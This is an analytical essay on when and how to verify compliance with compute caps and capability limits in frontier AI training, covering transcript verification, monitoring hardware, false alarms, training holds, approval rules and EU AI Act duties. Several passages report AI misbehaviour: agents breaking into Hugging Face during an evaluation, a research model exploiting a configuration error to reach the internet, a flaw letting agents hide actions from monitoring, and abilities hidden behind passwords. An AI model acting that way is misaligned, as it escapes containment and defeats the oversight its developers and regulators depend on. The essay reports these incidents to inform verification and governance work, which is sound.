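Rule enforcement is harder than proving ownership because the developer knows the true transcript and can use it to build a false one. It may even be willing to use more compute on the forgery than on the run. A method that would withstand this is what Shavit calls a Proof-of-Training-Transcript. He leaves finding a secure version to future research, but suggests several ways to make forgery harder. The rules could require every run to start from weights generated from a short, known seed, so that a developer could not present one long run as several short ones. The verifier could also keep some of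 its tests secret, as the IAEA does with some of its methods. This would help because the developer must commit to a transcript before it knows how the verifier will examine it.

Another suggestion is for the developer to commit to its settings and data before training starts, with the chip's firmware logging their hash. At that point the developer does not know what weights the run will produce or when the chips will take their snapshots, so it cannot construct a false transcript that ends in the right shard. This makes the late check much more informative, but Shavit sees no obvious way to extend early commitment to reinforcement learning in which the model generates its training data as it goes. That gap is serious if capability gains increasingly come from tuning.

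The repeated segments would run in a trusted cluster, a small set of chips that both sides accept, with no outside connection and no permanent storage. The developer would bring in the real data and weights, and the cluster would check them against the hashes, repeat the chosen segments, and output only whether the transcript passed. It could then run agreed compliance tests, such as measuring the final model's score on a benchmark. The verifier would never see the data, weights or settings. Because all of this would happen after the computation, the only interruptions during the run would be for taking snapshots and saving checkpoints.

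### The state of transcript verification

Researchers defeated early schemes with forged transcripts that passed the checks, and the problem was still open in mid-2025. Baker and colleagues list developing tests that detect code and data designed to fool partial re-running as one of the main research challenges. They combine re-running with sensors such as power meters, so that the declared work must be reproducible and account for all the computing the data centre appears to have done. They found plausible ways to address every difficulty they identified, but expect that states could get round the technical methods until research has advanced substantially. Harack and colleagues describe a scheme that would also need purpose-built verification hardware in data centres and a jointly verified data centre for the confidential computations.

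The 2026 proposals that replay sampled parts of a run, such as OVIG, belong to the same family. Other methods might eventually avoid the need for a trusted cluster, but they are not ready for frontier training either. Confidential computing uses chip features to encrypt data so that even the machine's operator can't read it. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, current versions give limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks and are typically unsuitable for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes of memory.

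A zero-knowledge proof would let the developer prove that a computation gave a stated result without revealing the inputs. Cankaya cites a system called zkLLM that took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove a single pass of 2,048 tokens through a finished model with 13 billion weights. Training would also require proofs of the updates to the weights.

The methods for preserving evidence from a training run are strong, but the methods for interpreting it are much weaker. One advantage of late checking is that a state could install recording equipment now and examine the records when the methods for interpreting them are better. Until then, it would have to act on what the existing methods could show.

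### Sealed evidence and later challenges

Cankaya's proposal relies on this separation. It records evidence on a data centre's cables, so it does not need new chips or firmware. Devices called network taps copy the traffic into and out of a group of machines, compute hashes of it, and send only the hashes to the verifier. The developer keeps the underlying data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes such taps on every information-carrying wire between a cluster and the outside world.

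Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random and challenges the developer to produce the data behind them. The data goes into an isolated evaluation environment inside the developer's facility. At least three sets of computers process it, one trusted by the developer, one by the verifier and one by a third party. They confirm that the data matches the hashes, repeat the computation, and check whether it complied with the rules. They release a result only if their outputs match, and if there is no problem, the result can be as short as the list of hashes examined. The developer fails the challenge if it cannot produce matching data.

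This arrangement addresses several weaknesses of a chip-based system. The parties do not have to trust each other's processors, only simple optical parts that both can inspect, such as splitters made of fused glass fibre. Confidential data never leaves the site, even in encrypted form. Cankaya wants installation to take weeks or months, and expects governments and companies to accept the system only if it costs less than 10% of the monitored hardware, ideally less than 1%. Nobody has yet built the complete system, so these are design goals. It also depends on the verifier knowing where all the data centres are, which Cankaya acknowledges is an important problem but leaves outside the proposal's scope.

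Its main argument for late checks is that the verifier can re-examine old records with new software. A developer that finds a way past today's tests must also guess what future tests will find. Cankaya sums up the principle as "capture everything, challenge and audit random samples after". He adds that the timing of audits still matters, because deterrence works only if the consequences come in time. That might require a quick penalty, or keeping the finished model encrypted until the check is over.

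The architecture is better suited to monitoring the use of finished models than their training. For ordinary use, a monitored group can be a few hundred chips, and the traffic at its boundary includes the text going in and out. The chips in a training run exchange far more data with each other, so the monitored group might have to include the whole cluster, or the taps would have to sample very fast internal links. In the discussion of the draft, Cankaya therefore advises starting with the use of models and relying on audits of the models themselves after training until training verification is ready.

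An audit of a finished model is much weaker than an audit of sealed training records. It suits a capability limit, because the verifier can test what the model does, though it can miss an ability that the developer has hidden behind a password. It is little help in checking a compute cap, because the verifier cannot tell from the weights how many tokens the developer used. Auditing finished models would let verification start sooner, but it gives up much of the evidence that the case for checking after the run depends on.

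### False alarms

Detection deters a covert adversary only if the other side believes that a failed check indicates cheating. But a recomputation may also fail to match because a cosmic ray flipped a bit or the checking software misjudged an unusual case. Cankaya recognises that deterrence weakens if the developer can pass off violations as malfunctions, and that the agreement soon collapses if the verifier treats every malfunction as a violation. The draft mentions the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on the basis of ambiguous technical evidence.

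Even a low error rate makes false alarms likely when there are many checks. If a compliant developer undergoes 771 checks a year and each has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the developer has a 54% chance of at least one false alarm that year. If the verifier repeats each failed check and the errors are independent, the yearly chance that any false alarm survives the repetition falls below 0.1%. But a software bug would probably produce the same wrong answer both times.

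Readers of Cankaya's draft thought cheaters could exploit this. The system would use AI inspectors for questions that need judgment, such as whether someone used a model for a forbidden purpose, and one reader expected the inspectors to flag many innocent cases. Another argued that a violator could get away with violations even if they were sampled, by keeping them within the normal range of errors until repeated false alarms led the verifier to ignore anomalies. If the verifier acted on only half of its justified alarms, a 90% chance of detection would in effect fall to 45%. The same reader thought the ambiguity would be worst in audits of finished models.

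In the draft, Cankaya responds by proposing that the parties test the system until they know its typical false alarms and their causes. They would also agree beforehand on stages of disclosure and investigation that end by attributing the anomaly to error or malice. Finally, they would set a permitted rate of faults, because a verifier's device could leak one bit of information with each deliberate failure. The draft leaves open what an investigation would involve.

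Exact recomputation would remove some false alarms. When a reader doubted that it was practical, Cankaya replied that repeated runs of the same model under fixed conditions normally give identical results. He attributed the exceptions he had found to operations whose order depends on which processor finishes first. The reader accepted this for running finished models but thought training was much harder to reproduce. Proof-of-Learning avoids part of this difficulty by restarting from saved checkpoints and tolerating small differences, though a wider tolerance also makes forgery easier. Neither approach helps when an AI inspector has to judge what a computation was for.

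A false alarm is less disruptive after a training run than during it. After the run, the verifier can repeat a test on the same sealed records, bring in a third party or wait for better software, and a compliant developer loses no training time in the meantime. During the run, a false alarm may force a choice between stopping an expensive computation and letting a possible violation continue. But a violator also benefits from a long inquiry after the run, because it can use the finished model until the inquiry ends.

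## The case for checking before and during the run

If the verifier stops a run halfway, the developer never gets the finished model. Nobody then has to track down copies of the weights, work out what the developer earned from them, or set a penalty large enough to cancel the gain. This matters most when the threat of exposure and punishment would not deter the developer. In *Proving the Negative*, a War on the Rocks article on arms control, Daley (2026) writes that a regime "provides information, not a warning" if it detects a forbidden run only after the developer has trained and copied the model.

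### What each design can stop

The simplest early check is an advance declaration, in which the developer tells the verifier that it is about to start a run above a certain size. A declaration makes some violations easier to prove early, though it doesn't stop anything by itself. The hypothetical 100-day run exceeds its cap of 10²⁶ FLOP on day 40. Suppose the rules also require developers to declare any run above 10²⁵ FLOP, which this run reaches on day 4. If the developer hasn't declared it, the verifier can prove a violation just by showing that a run of this size exists, and has 36 days to do so before the run reaches the cap.

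Daley considers an agreement between the United States and China that would set no cap on training runs but would require each state to declare any run above a set size before starting it and to accept monitoring. Daley thinks this could suit both sides if neither expects a small lead to last. A state that expected its lead to be decisive would have no reason to warn its rival by declaring a run.

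A developer can get around a declaration rule by declaring a false plan, such as the legal 38-day run, or by hiding the run. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated training spread over many small sites with ordinary internet connections. The results suggest that about $1.6 million of hardware, in clusters too small to fall under any proposed registration rule, could exceed 10²⁴ FLOP within two years. Exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP would take about $3.8 billion of hardware. Hidden runs are therefore a much greater problem for rules with low thresholds.

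Under an approval rule, a training run is illegal until the verifier approves it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects powerful AI to kill everyone if companies build it under current conditions, has published a draft treaty with such a rule on the website If Anyone Builds It. Article IV bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and tuning runs above 10²³. Anyone planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP must first report it to an international agency, hand over all the training code and an estimate of the compute, and give the agency's staff supervised access to the data. If the agency does not answer within 30 days, the run may go ahead. The agency can extend this period as often as it likes, though states can appeal against excessive delays. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B used about 38 times as much compute as the treaty would allow, so the approval procedure would apply only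 to runs far below the frontier.

Salvador (2024), in *Certified Safe*, proposes approval for frontier models themselves. The scheme would cover US runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and follows the way the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. It has five phases, each ending in a gate that the developer can pass only with the regulator's approval:

- Ideation: the developer reports how much compute it plans to use.
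- Before Training: the regulator decides whether to authorise the run.
- Training: the regulator lists the requirements for legal deployment, and the developer plans experiments to show that the model meets them.
- Compliance Showing and Finding: the developer carries out the experiments on the trained model, and the regulator decides whether and how it may deploy the model.
- Post-Deployment: the developer keeps up the safety and security measures that the regulator has set.

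Authorisation before training is the regulator's main chance to prevent the model from existing. To get it, the developer must specify the design, data, compute, and safeguards, and predict how well the model will perform at successive checkpoints, with a margin of error. The developer has a reason to predict accurately, because it risks a pause if a checkpoint does better than predicted and has to pay for safeguards it doesn't need if its prediction is too high. But new abilities can appear suddenly, and Salvador would allow wide margins for unusual models. Wider margins make a surprising result less informative to the regulator.

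Salvador also accepts that a first version of the scheme might require approval only before release, and add a requirement for approval before training once models become more attractive to thieves. The earlier requirement may also take longer for legal reasons. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that US courts would probably allow approval rules for AI, including rules on training, but that Congress would have to pass new legislation first. They also worry that normal US agency procedures may be too slow for AI.

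Neither declaration nor approval helps much if the developer departs from its plan. MIRI's treaty would therefore let the agency monitor an approved run and ask for checkpoints at any time. The agency would approve certain small changes to the training procedure in advance, and the developer would report each change when making it. If monitoring revealed worrying abilities or behaviour, the agency could order a pause until it considered the run safe. The order could cover a whole class of runs, so the agency could pause several competing developers at once.

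A pause order works only if the developer obeys it. Expiring chip licences would make stopping a run depend less on the developer's cooperation. Each chip would work at full speed only while it held a valid licence, a signed digital permission that runs out after a set time or amount of computation. The verifier could stop a run by withholding the next licence. If licences last seven days and the verifier learns of the violation on day 50 of the 100-day run, the chips stop by day 57, with at least 43% of the planned compute unused. Shorter licences would stop the run sooner, but a fault in the renewal system could then halt compliant runs too.

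The weak point of licence checks is tampering. MIRI's *Summary* of ways to verify international agreements describes a related design, in which a second computer attached to each chip does the monitoring. MIRI warns that a well-resourced attacker could extract the private key from a current chip and use it to fake the chip's location. Such an attacker might also disable a licence check, so the verifier would still have to inspect the chips. MIRI thinks data centre inspections could begin almost immediately with existing technology.

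### Early checks in law and company policy

The United States came closest to advance declaration with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. According to Rahman, it required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, or above 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and to disclose how they managed security and other risks. The order covered both planned and ongoing training. Like the EU's notification duty, it gave the government information but no power to refuse a run. Salvador noted in August 2024 that no existing model had reached the 10²⁶ threshold, and President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, so it provides little evidence about how well declaration works.

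California's SB 1047 would have required a developer, before training a very large model, to have a written safety protocol, protection against theft and a way to shut the model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. California later passed SB 53, which Rahman describes as a law on transparency and incident reporting for developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. It bans false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million. A fine of that size would do little to deter a developer that expects to gain $300 million from a violation. The law also doesn't require developers to get permission before training.

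Some companies set their own schedules for checks during training. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes evaluations before deployment, during training and after deployment. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, called for an evaluation whenever effective compute grew fourfold, and at least every three months. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were additional compute. OpenAI's first policy, published that December, called for an evaluation whenever effective compute doubled.

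Such intervals leave long gaps near the end of a run. Under the doubling rule, a developer that tested its model on day 25 of the 100-day run would test it again on day 50 and then not until day 100. Under the fourfold rule, it would not test again until day 100 unless the three-month rule required a test sooner. The intervals suited a gradual rise in capability with compute, but they were poorly suited to catching a violation in progress.

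Anthropic's October 2024 revision kept the fourfold increase as a trigger for a full assessment but lengthened the calendar interval to six months. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, distinguishes research, internal deployment, and external deployment, and says the company requires a safety review before a model advances to the next stage. It also says OpenAI requires stronger evidence throughout training that the model acts as its developers intend.

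### Safety cases and embedded evaluators

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case: a comprehensive, evidence-based argument that the risks are acceptable, as is common in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called the safety case an aspiration because AI models gain new and complex behaviour with each increase in capability.

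Several senior managers would review the document, and each could veto the run. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists the head of the research department or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist as examples. The managers in charge of the run would be accountable for the safety case and for handling incidents, including in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, the affected run would pause automatically.

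The guidelines also call for records of what AI agents did in training, stored so that nobody can alter them. These records would also help with an investigation after the run. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that OpenAI recommended using checkpoints from the run to test whether a model could escape its isolated environment. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a developer could complete pretraining without a safety case.

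By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases. Its safety advisory group may review decisions about whether the safeguards are sufficient, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee those decisions. All of these people belong to OpenAI or its foundation. Their vetoes can stop a run that the company itself considers unsafe, but they don't stop a developer that wants to break the rule and finish first. Zvi Mowshowitz, commenting on the announcement in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, was unsure whether the guidelines would be enough, but thought that carrying them out in full would greatly improve on current practice.

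Outside evaluators could be more independent. In September, Anthropic committed to placing third-party evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. An embedded evaluator could see a change of plan during the run without waiting for the developer to report it. It is unclear whether either company had placed any evaluators by early December. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for legislation to require them. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the evaluators would have access similar to an employee's. The legislation would also require companies to assess risks before training a new frontier model, and it would let regulators block training they considered too dangerous. Of these measures, only the power to block training would allow regulators to use an evaluator's findings to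 stop a run against the developer's wishes.

In a 2026 pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. In-run monitoring by the developer alone might have missed these problems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but that METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

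### The training holds of 2026

OpenAI interrupted its own training twice in the summer and autumn of 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a security evaluation in July. The second was early signs that Astra, a model then in development, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in OpenAI's safety policy.

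OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold longer while the company studied model behaviour in smaller runs. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the stricter security requirements caused significant costs and delays to frontier research.

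The second pause followed an incident in September, when a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, then used teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI fixed. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that reinforcement learning and internal use of the models resumed on 1 October, so the pause must have begun around 20 September. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, but OpenAI's own report gives 20 September, which fits the 11-day pause.

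These pauses are good evidence that a developer can stop frontier reinforcement learning and resume it days or weeks later. They are weaker evidence that pretraining can be paused, although developers already restart pretraining from checkpoints after hardware failures. They also don't show that a developer would obey an outside order to pause. OpenAI chose when to stop, what to exempt and when to resume, and it had an interest in containing models that were attacking other companies' systems.

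OpenAI also introduced a rule for much shorter interruptions. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary is false, the responsible teams should pause the affected activity. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the inference compute (the compute used to run the models) that it covers. A half-hour pause would be cheap by comparison. It would waste about $42,000 in a hypothetical run that costs $2 million a day, so a verifier could raise many false alarms at modest cost if it settled most of them this quickly.

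### What a hold costs

Longer holds are expensive because rivals keep improving. Rahman cites estimates that the computing power a dollar buys grows 1.37-fold a year, the efficiency of pretraining algorithms threefold, and spending on frontier training runs 3.5-fold. Together these imply that effective compute grows by

1.37 × 3 × 3.5 ≈ 14.4 times a year

Growth by a factor of 14.4 a year is about 25% a month, compounded. If a developer pauses a run for a month and then finishes it as planned, its rivals will by then be able to train with about 25% more effective compute than on the original finishing date.

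Progress would be much slower under a treaty like MIRI's. After corresponding with the people who wrote a proposal with the same compute limits, Rahman assumes annual growth of 6% for hardware, 50% for software and 3% for spending. A month's hold would then set a developer back by about 4%.

| Length of hold | Growth at current rates | Growth under a strict treaty |
|---|---|---|
| 11 days (OpenAI, September) | 8% | 1.5% |
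| Two weeks (OpenAI, August) | 11% | 2% |
| One month | 25% | 4% |
| Six weeks (Anthropic, from November) | 36% | 6% |

In the last current example, Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had postponed pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said no safety or security incident had prompted it.

A 25% difference in effective compute has a limited effect on a model's capability, which grows at best with the logarithm of compute. The commercial loss from a delay could be much larger. In the invented case, a 30-day hold costs about $430 million in lost sales, plus $60 million if the chips stand idle. That is more than the $300 million the developer would gain by violating the rule. If every declared run had to wait a month, developers would have a strong reason not to declare their runs. This is a serious problem for approval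 rules with long review periods, unless developers can apply well before they are ready to train.

A hold before the run usually sets the developer back less than one during it, because the developer can use the time to improve its methods. A developer in the middle of a run is tied to its original design, though it can limit its loss by starting again with better methods. Suppose the 100-day run stops on day 50 and may resume on day 80. At current growth rates, effective compute per day would have grown by about 80% since the run began. If the developer could use all this growth at once, it could repeat the entire run in about 56 days, compared with 50 days to finish the old one. Without the growth in spending, starting again would take about 73 days. A month's pause may therefore cause most of the delay that starting over would.

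The commercial loss mostly disappears if rivals have to stop too. In the invented case, they would catch up 30 days later, so the developer would keep its seven-week lead. It would still earn the money a month late and might pay $60 million for idle chips, although it could use them for other permitted work, such as serving existing models. The hold would favor companies that had just released a model, because they would keep earning from it while companies about to finish one had to wait.

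OpenAI has drawn a similar conclusion from its own pauses. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, says that OpenAI said halting training had hurt its competitive position and that it had not known whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. The company proposed common standards so that more cautious developers would not be at a disadvantage. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards whenever their models were about to cross a set level of capability.

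OpenAI would measure that level partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts how a text continues. A developer can measure this at any checkpoint, so it could serve as a trigger during pretraining. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures, because these come from its internal code. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

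A common hold within one country would still let foreign rivals continue. Mathur reports Amodei's estimate that leading US companies are often only a few months apart, while Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind US ones. A six-week delay would use up about an eighth to a quarter of the US lead over China. In KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Amodei rejects stopping AI development altogether, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He argues instead that companies should slow down enough to steer safely.

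An international agreement would make holds less of a setback for its members by slowing progress everywhere, but it would also give violators more time. Rahman calculates from the growth rates how long a run can usefully last before a later, faster run overtakes it. The limit is about four and a half months at current rates and about two years under the strict treaty, so a violator of the treaty could use fewer chips for much longer. The verifier would also have more time to find the run, and Rahman expects inspections, whistleblowers and financial investigations to be more likely to expose longer runs.

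### What early checks reveal

A verifier that can stop a run has to learn about it while the information is still valuable to rivals. Under MIRI's treaty, the agency would receive the full training code before the start of every run above 10²² FLOP. It would have to keep the code confidential unless it found a violation, when it would give all the parties enough information to judge for themselves. Salvador's scheme would also collect the complete design before training, but would let developers mark what they consider proprietary. Salvador points out that aircraft makers submit expensive designs to the US regulator, and that these are not regularly stolen. The comparison is less reassuring for an agreement between rival states, because the other side may be the one most able to steal the designs.

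Daley shows that even a narrow declaration can reveal a lot once monitoring is added. To check the size of a run, a monitor might ask about chip stocks, how the chips are connected, how busy they are, and what they are computing. The answers could show how quickly a state can bring computing power together, where its bottlenecks are, and which sites do national security work. A series of brief compliance reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially if the other side combines the reports with satellite images, power use and hiring data. Better analysis by AI would help a monitor find violations, but also learn secrets from the same records.

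Fear of espionage can create a vicious circle. A worried state allows less monitoring, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement then use the doubt to demand more intrusive checks, which increase the fear of espionage. Daley compares this with the nuclear test-ban talks of 1963, when Washington wanted seven on-site inspections a year and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, not seismological calculations. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

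Daley proposes designing the monitoring so that the compliance result can be separated from everything else, and so that the inspected side can check what the monitor has collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of other information in six limited verification tasks, but Daley considers it unproven that this could work across a whole agreement against a hostile state. Daley still wants continuous or in-training checks rather than waiting until the information is old, along with a rapid procedure for challenges and penalties that increase in steps. The reason is that a check that protects every secret until the run is over may come too late to prevent the violation that matters most.

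## The case for checking between the end of the run and release

When a training run ends, the verifier can test the finished model instead of a plan or a half-trained checkpoint. Nobody outside the company has used the model yet, so if it fails, the developer can still decide not to release it. Checking at this point suits capability limits particularly well.

The verifier also has more evidence at this point than at any earlier one. Harack and colleagues compare what it can examine at each phase. Before the run, it can examine only the training plan, which contains the data, code and settings. During the run, it can also test checkpoints, but it would have to repeat the tests many times, so they would need to be quick, use few resources and probably be automatic. After the run, it can check the plan to see whether the inputs were allowed, use the transcript to check that those inputs produced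 this model, and run evaluations to see what the model can do. The only evidence it may lack is short-lived data that the developer didn't store, such as the individual corrections to the weights.

Harack and colleagues accept the risk that a developer could complete a forbidden run before anyone catches it, partly because developers often want checks delayed, and partly because a regime that starts with late checks could later add earlier ones. This risk is harder to accept if the rule was meant to stop the model from being created, not just released.

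### The model of Gillis, Nelson and Spiess

The economic argument for this stage comes from Gillis and colleagues, who model a firm that uses an algorithm to make decisions. Their example is a lender deciding who gets credit. The firm wants profit, while the regulator also cares about other things, such as harm to borrowers who can't repay. Events happen in this order:

1. The regulator may restrict the inputs, for example by banning the use of certain personal data.
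2. The firm sees its training data, τ, and chooses a decision policy, f.
3. The regulator may restrict which policies the firm can use, taking into account what the training data showed.
4. The firm deploys the policy, and the state of the world, θ, becomes known. The firm earns a profit of Π(f, θ), and the regulator gets a utility of U(f, θ).
5. The regulator may penalise the firm for bad outcomes.

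Without any rules, the firm chooses the policy with the highest expected profit given its data:

f = argmax E[Π(f, θ) | τ]

Gillis and colleagues find input rules rigid because the regulator has to write them before anyone has seen the data. They find outcome rules blunt because outcomes depend partly on luck. A lender may make a sensible decision and still lose money in a recession. The firm takes too many risks if the penalty is too mild and becomes overcautious if it is too harsh. A rule about the trained model avoids both problems because it applies to what the firm chose, given what it knew at the time.

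In their numerical example, the lender chooses between a risky policy that gives credit to many people and a conservative one that gives it only to very safe borrowers. The payoffs depend on whether the economy turns out stable or unstable:

| Policy | Lender, stable | Lender, unstable | Regulator, stable | Regulator, unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 6 | 2 | 5 | −1 |
| Conservative | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

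The training data have a one-in-four chance of being discouraging, which means they show with certainty that the economy will be unstable. Otherwise the data are encouraging, and the economy turns out stable two-thirds of the time. The lender always earns more from the risky policy. The regulator also prefers that policy when the data are encouraging, because it expects a utility of 3 from it and 2 from the conservative one, so the two disagree only when the data are discouraging.

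The table below shows the average results under each kind of rule, where c is the cost of examining a trained model. Input and outcome rules cost nothing to enforce in the example. The lender's profit of 3.25 in the fourth row follows from the payoffs.

| Rule | What the lender does | Regulator's utility | Lender's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Always risky | 2 | 4 |
| Lender may not use the signal in its data | Always risky | 2 | 4 |
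| Bad outcome cuts lender's result to −6 | Always conservative | 2 | 2.5 |
| Bad outcome cuts lender's result to 0 | Risky only when data are encouraging | 2.75 | 3.25 |
| Regulator examines the model before deployment | Risky only when data are encouraging | 2.75 − c | 3.75 |
| Regulator examines the model only after a bad outcome | Risky only when data are encouraging | 2.75 − c/4 | 3.75 |

If c is below 0.75, the regulator does better to examine the lender's model before deployment than to have no rule. Above 0.75, the examination costs more than it gains.

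But the example supports checking before release less strongly than this suggests. The outcome rule fails only because a penalty of −6 is too harsh. With these payoffs, any penalty that left the lender with a result between −3 and 1 would make it choose what the regulator wants, without any loss. Gillis and colleagues acknowledge that a milder penalty works here, but point out that it might not work if the data were less conclusive. Suppose discouraging data still left a 40% chance of a stable economy. The regulator would prefer the conservative policy, by 2 to 1.4. If the regulator could at most cut the lender's result to zero, the lender would expect 2.4 from the risky policy and 2.2 from the conservative one, so it would choose the risky one.

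The last row of the table is a bigger problem for pre-release checks. The regulator can keep the same rule about the trained model but examine the model only after a bad outcome. The lender complies because it expects to be found out, and the average cost falls to a quarter. So the example mainly supports writing rules about the trained model, and doesn't show that the regulator should check compliance before release.

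### When an earlier check is worth its cost

In the example, the threat of a later check always deters violations, so an earlier check would have none to prevent. Gillis and colleagues favour checking before deployment when the regulator can't punish the firm enough afterwards, or when damage would be difficult or costly to repair. Both conditions are plausible for frontier AI.

A simple extension of their example shows how much this matters. Suppose a share q of finished models break the rule despite the threat, and each does harm H before a later check can stop it. A check costs c, and a regulator that waits for bad outcomes would examine only a share s of the models. If a pre-release check catches every violation, checking all models before release is worthwhile when

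qH > (1 − s)c

If a check costs $5 million, a later regime would examine a quarter of the models, and 2% of models break the rule, H must be above about $188 million. That is a low threshold for a rule meant to prevent catastrophes, but it is much higher if checks delay releases. In the invented case, a 30-day hold cost the compliant developer about $430 million in lost sales. Counting that loss for every model would raise the threshold to about $22 billion, though the true figure would be lower because rivals would gain some of those sales. The length of the hold therefore probably matters far more than the verifier's budget.

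The setting also differs from frontier AI in ways that affect the result. In the basic model, the regulator knows everything the lender's data showed and which policy the lender chose. Gillis and colleagues then consider a regulator that sees only a simplified description of a complex model. Here the lender has a third, imprecise policy, which is worse for both sides. A description that only distinguishes this policy from the other two is useless, because the regulator needs to know whether the lender chose the risky policy or the conservative one. A description that distinguishes the risky policy from the other two works as well as complete information. The same difficulty arises in safety tests for frontier models, where a high overall score doesn't help if the rule is about one dangerous ability that appears only after someone enters a password.

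Gillis and colleagues also describe conditions that favour restrictions before training, such as severe disagreement between the regulator and the firm or little advance knowledge of what training will produce. They note that worries about AI as an existential risk often reflect a combination of these conditions. They would also consider checks before training if someone might steal the model. Their framework therefore gives less support to a pre-release check in the most dangerous cases than in lending.

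They compare checks of trained algorithms with US car regulation. Manufacturers must show that a new model is safe before production, and regulators can still order recalls once cars are on the road. A similar combination may suit AI, although a recall can't retrieve weights that were available for anyone to download.

A pre-release check can also apply to the wrong company. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model one company that makes a general-purpose model and another that adapts it for a particular use. They find that a weak safety standard that applies only to the second company can make the final product less safe.

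The following numbers are invented, but the calculation uses Laufer and colleagues' simplest model. The companies split revenue equally, revenue is four times the product's final safety level, and each company pays the square of the safety it adds. Without a rule, each adds 1, so the product reaches 2. If the regulator requires the second company to bring the product to 1.6, the first company does best by adding nothing, because the second has to meet the standard anyway. The product's safety then falls from 2 to 1.6. They find that appropriate standards for both companies avoid this problem and can leave both better off. This is a reason to check the original developer's model before it goes to other companies, as well as the products they build with it.

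### What the law requires before release

The EU AI Act has an early duty to notify and later duties tied to release. Under Article 52, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after its model meets the compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. The two-week deadline still applies after the 2026 amendments, according to the Commission's *Article 52* page, which gives the law as of 27 July 2026.

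The hypothetical 100-day run reaches 10²⁵ FLOP on day 4. If the notice period started when the run reached the threshold, the developer would have until day 18 to notify. But if the developer knew a week before the start that the run would cross the threshold, the deadline would be day 7. Erben and colleagues recommend notification shortly before training, once the developer has settled its plan. They suggest that the notice include the cluster's specifications, the expected efficiency, the method used to estimate compute, the shortest and longest planned durations, and the expected completion date. A verifier could use that date to schedule a pre-release check.

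The developer isn't asking for permission when it notifies the Commission. It may argue in the notification that the model poses no systemic risk despite its compute, but Erben and colleagues expect this to be difficult before training, when there is no model to test. If the developer doesn't notify the Commission, the Commission may still designate the model as posing systemic risk once it learns of the model, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*.

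The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary code that developers can sign to show how they meet their duties under the Act, adds a deadline at release. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), signatories must submit a Safety and Security Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, before placing a model on the market. The report describes the model and how the developer assessed and reduced its systemic risks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the risk assessment process applies before major deployment decisions, including significant updates to existing models. Otherwise, a developer could get a modest model through the process and then improve it.

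Signatories must also have a safety framework before release. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* on artificialintelligenceact.eu says the framework sets out what triggers an evaluation, so some checks could happen earlier, depending on the triggers. But the developer carries out these evaluations itself, and it doesn't have to wait for the AI Office to approve its report. If the report arrives the day before release, the AI Office has no realistic chance to repeat the tests first.

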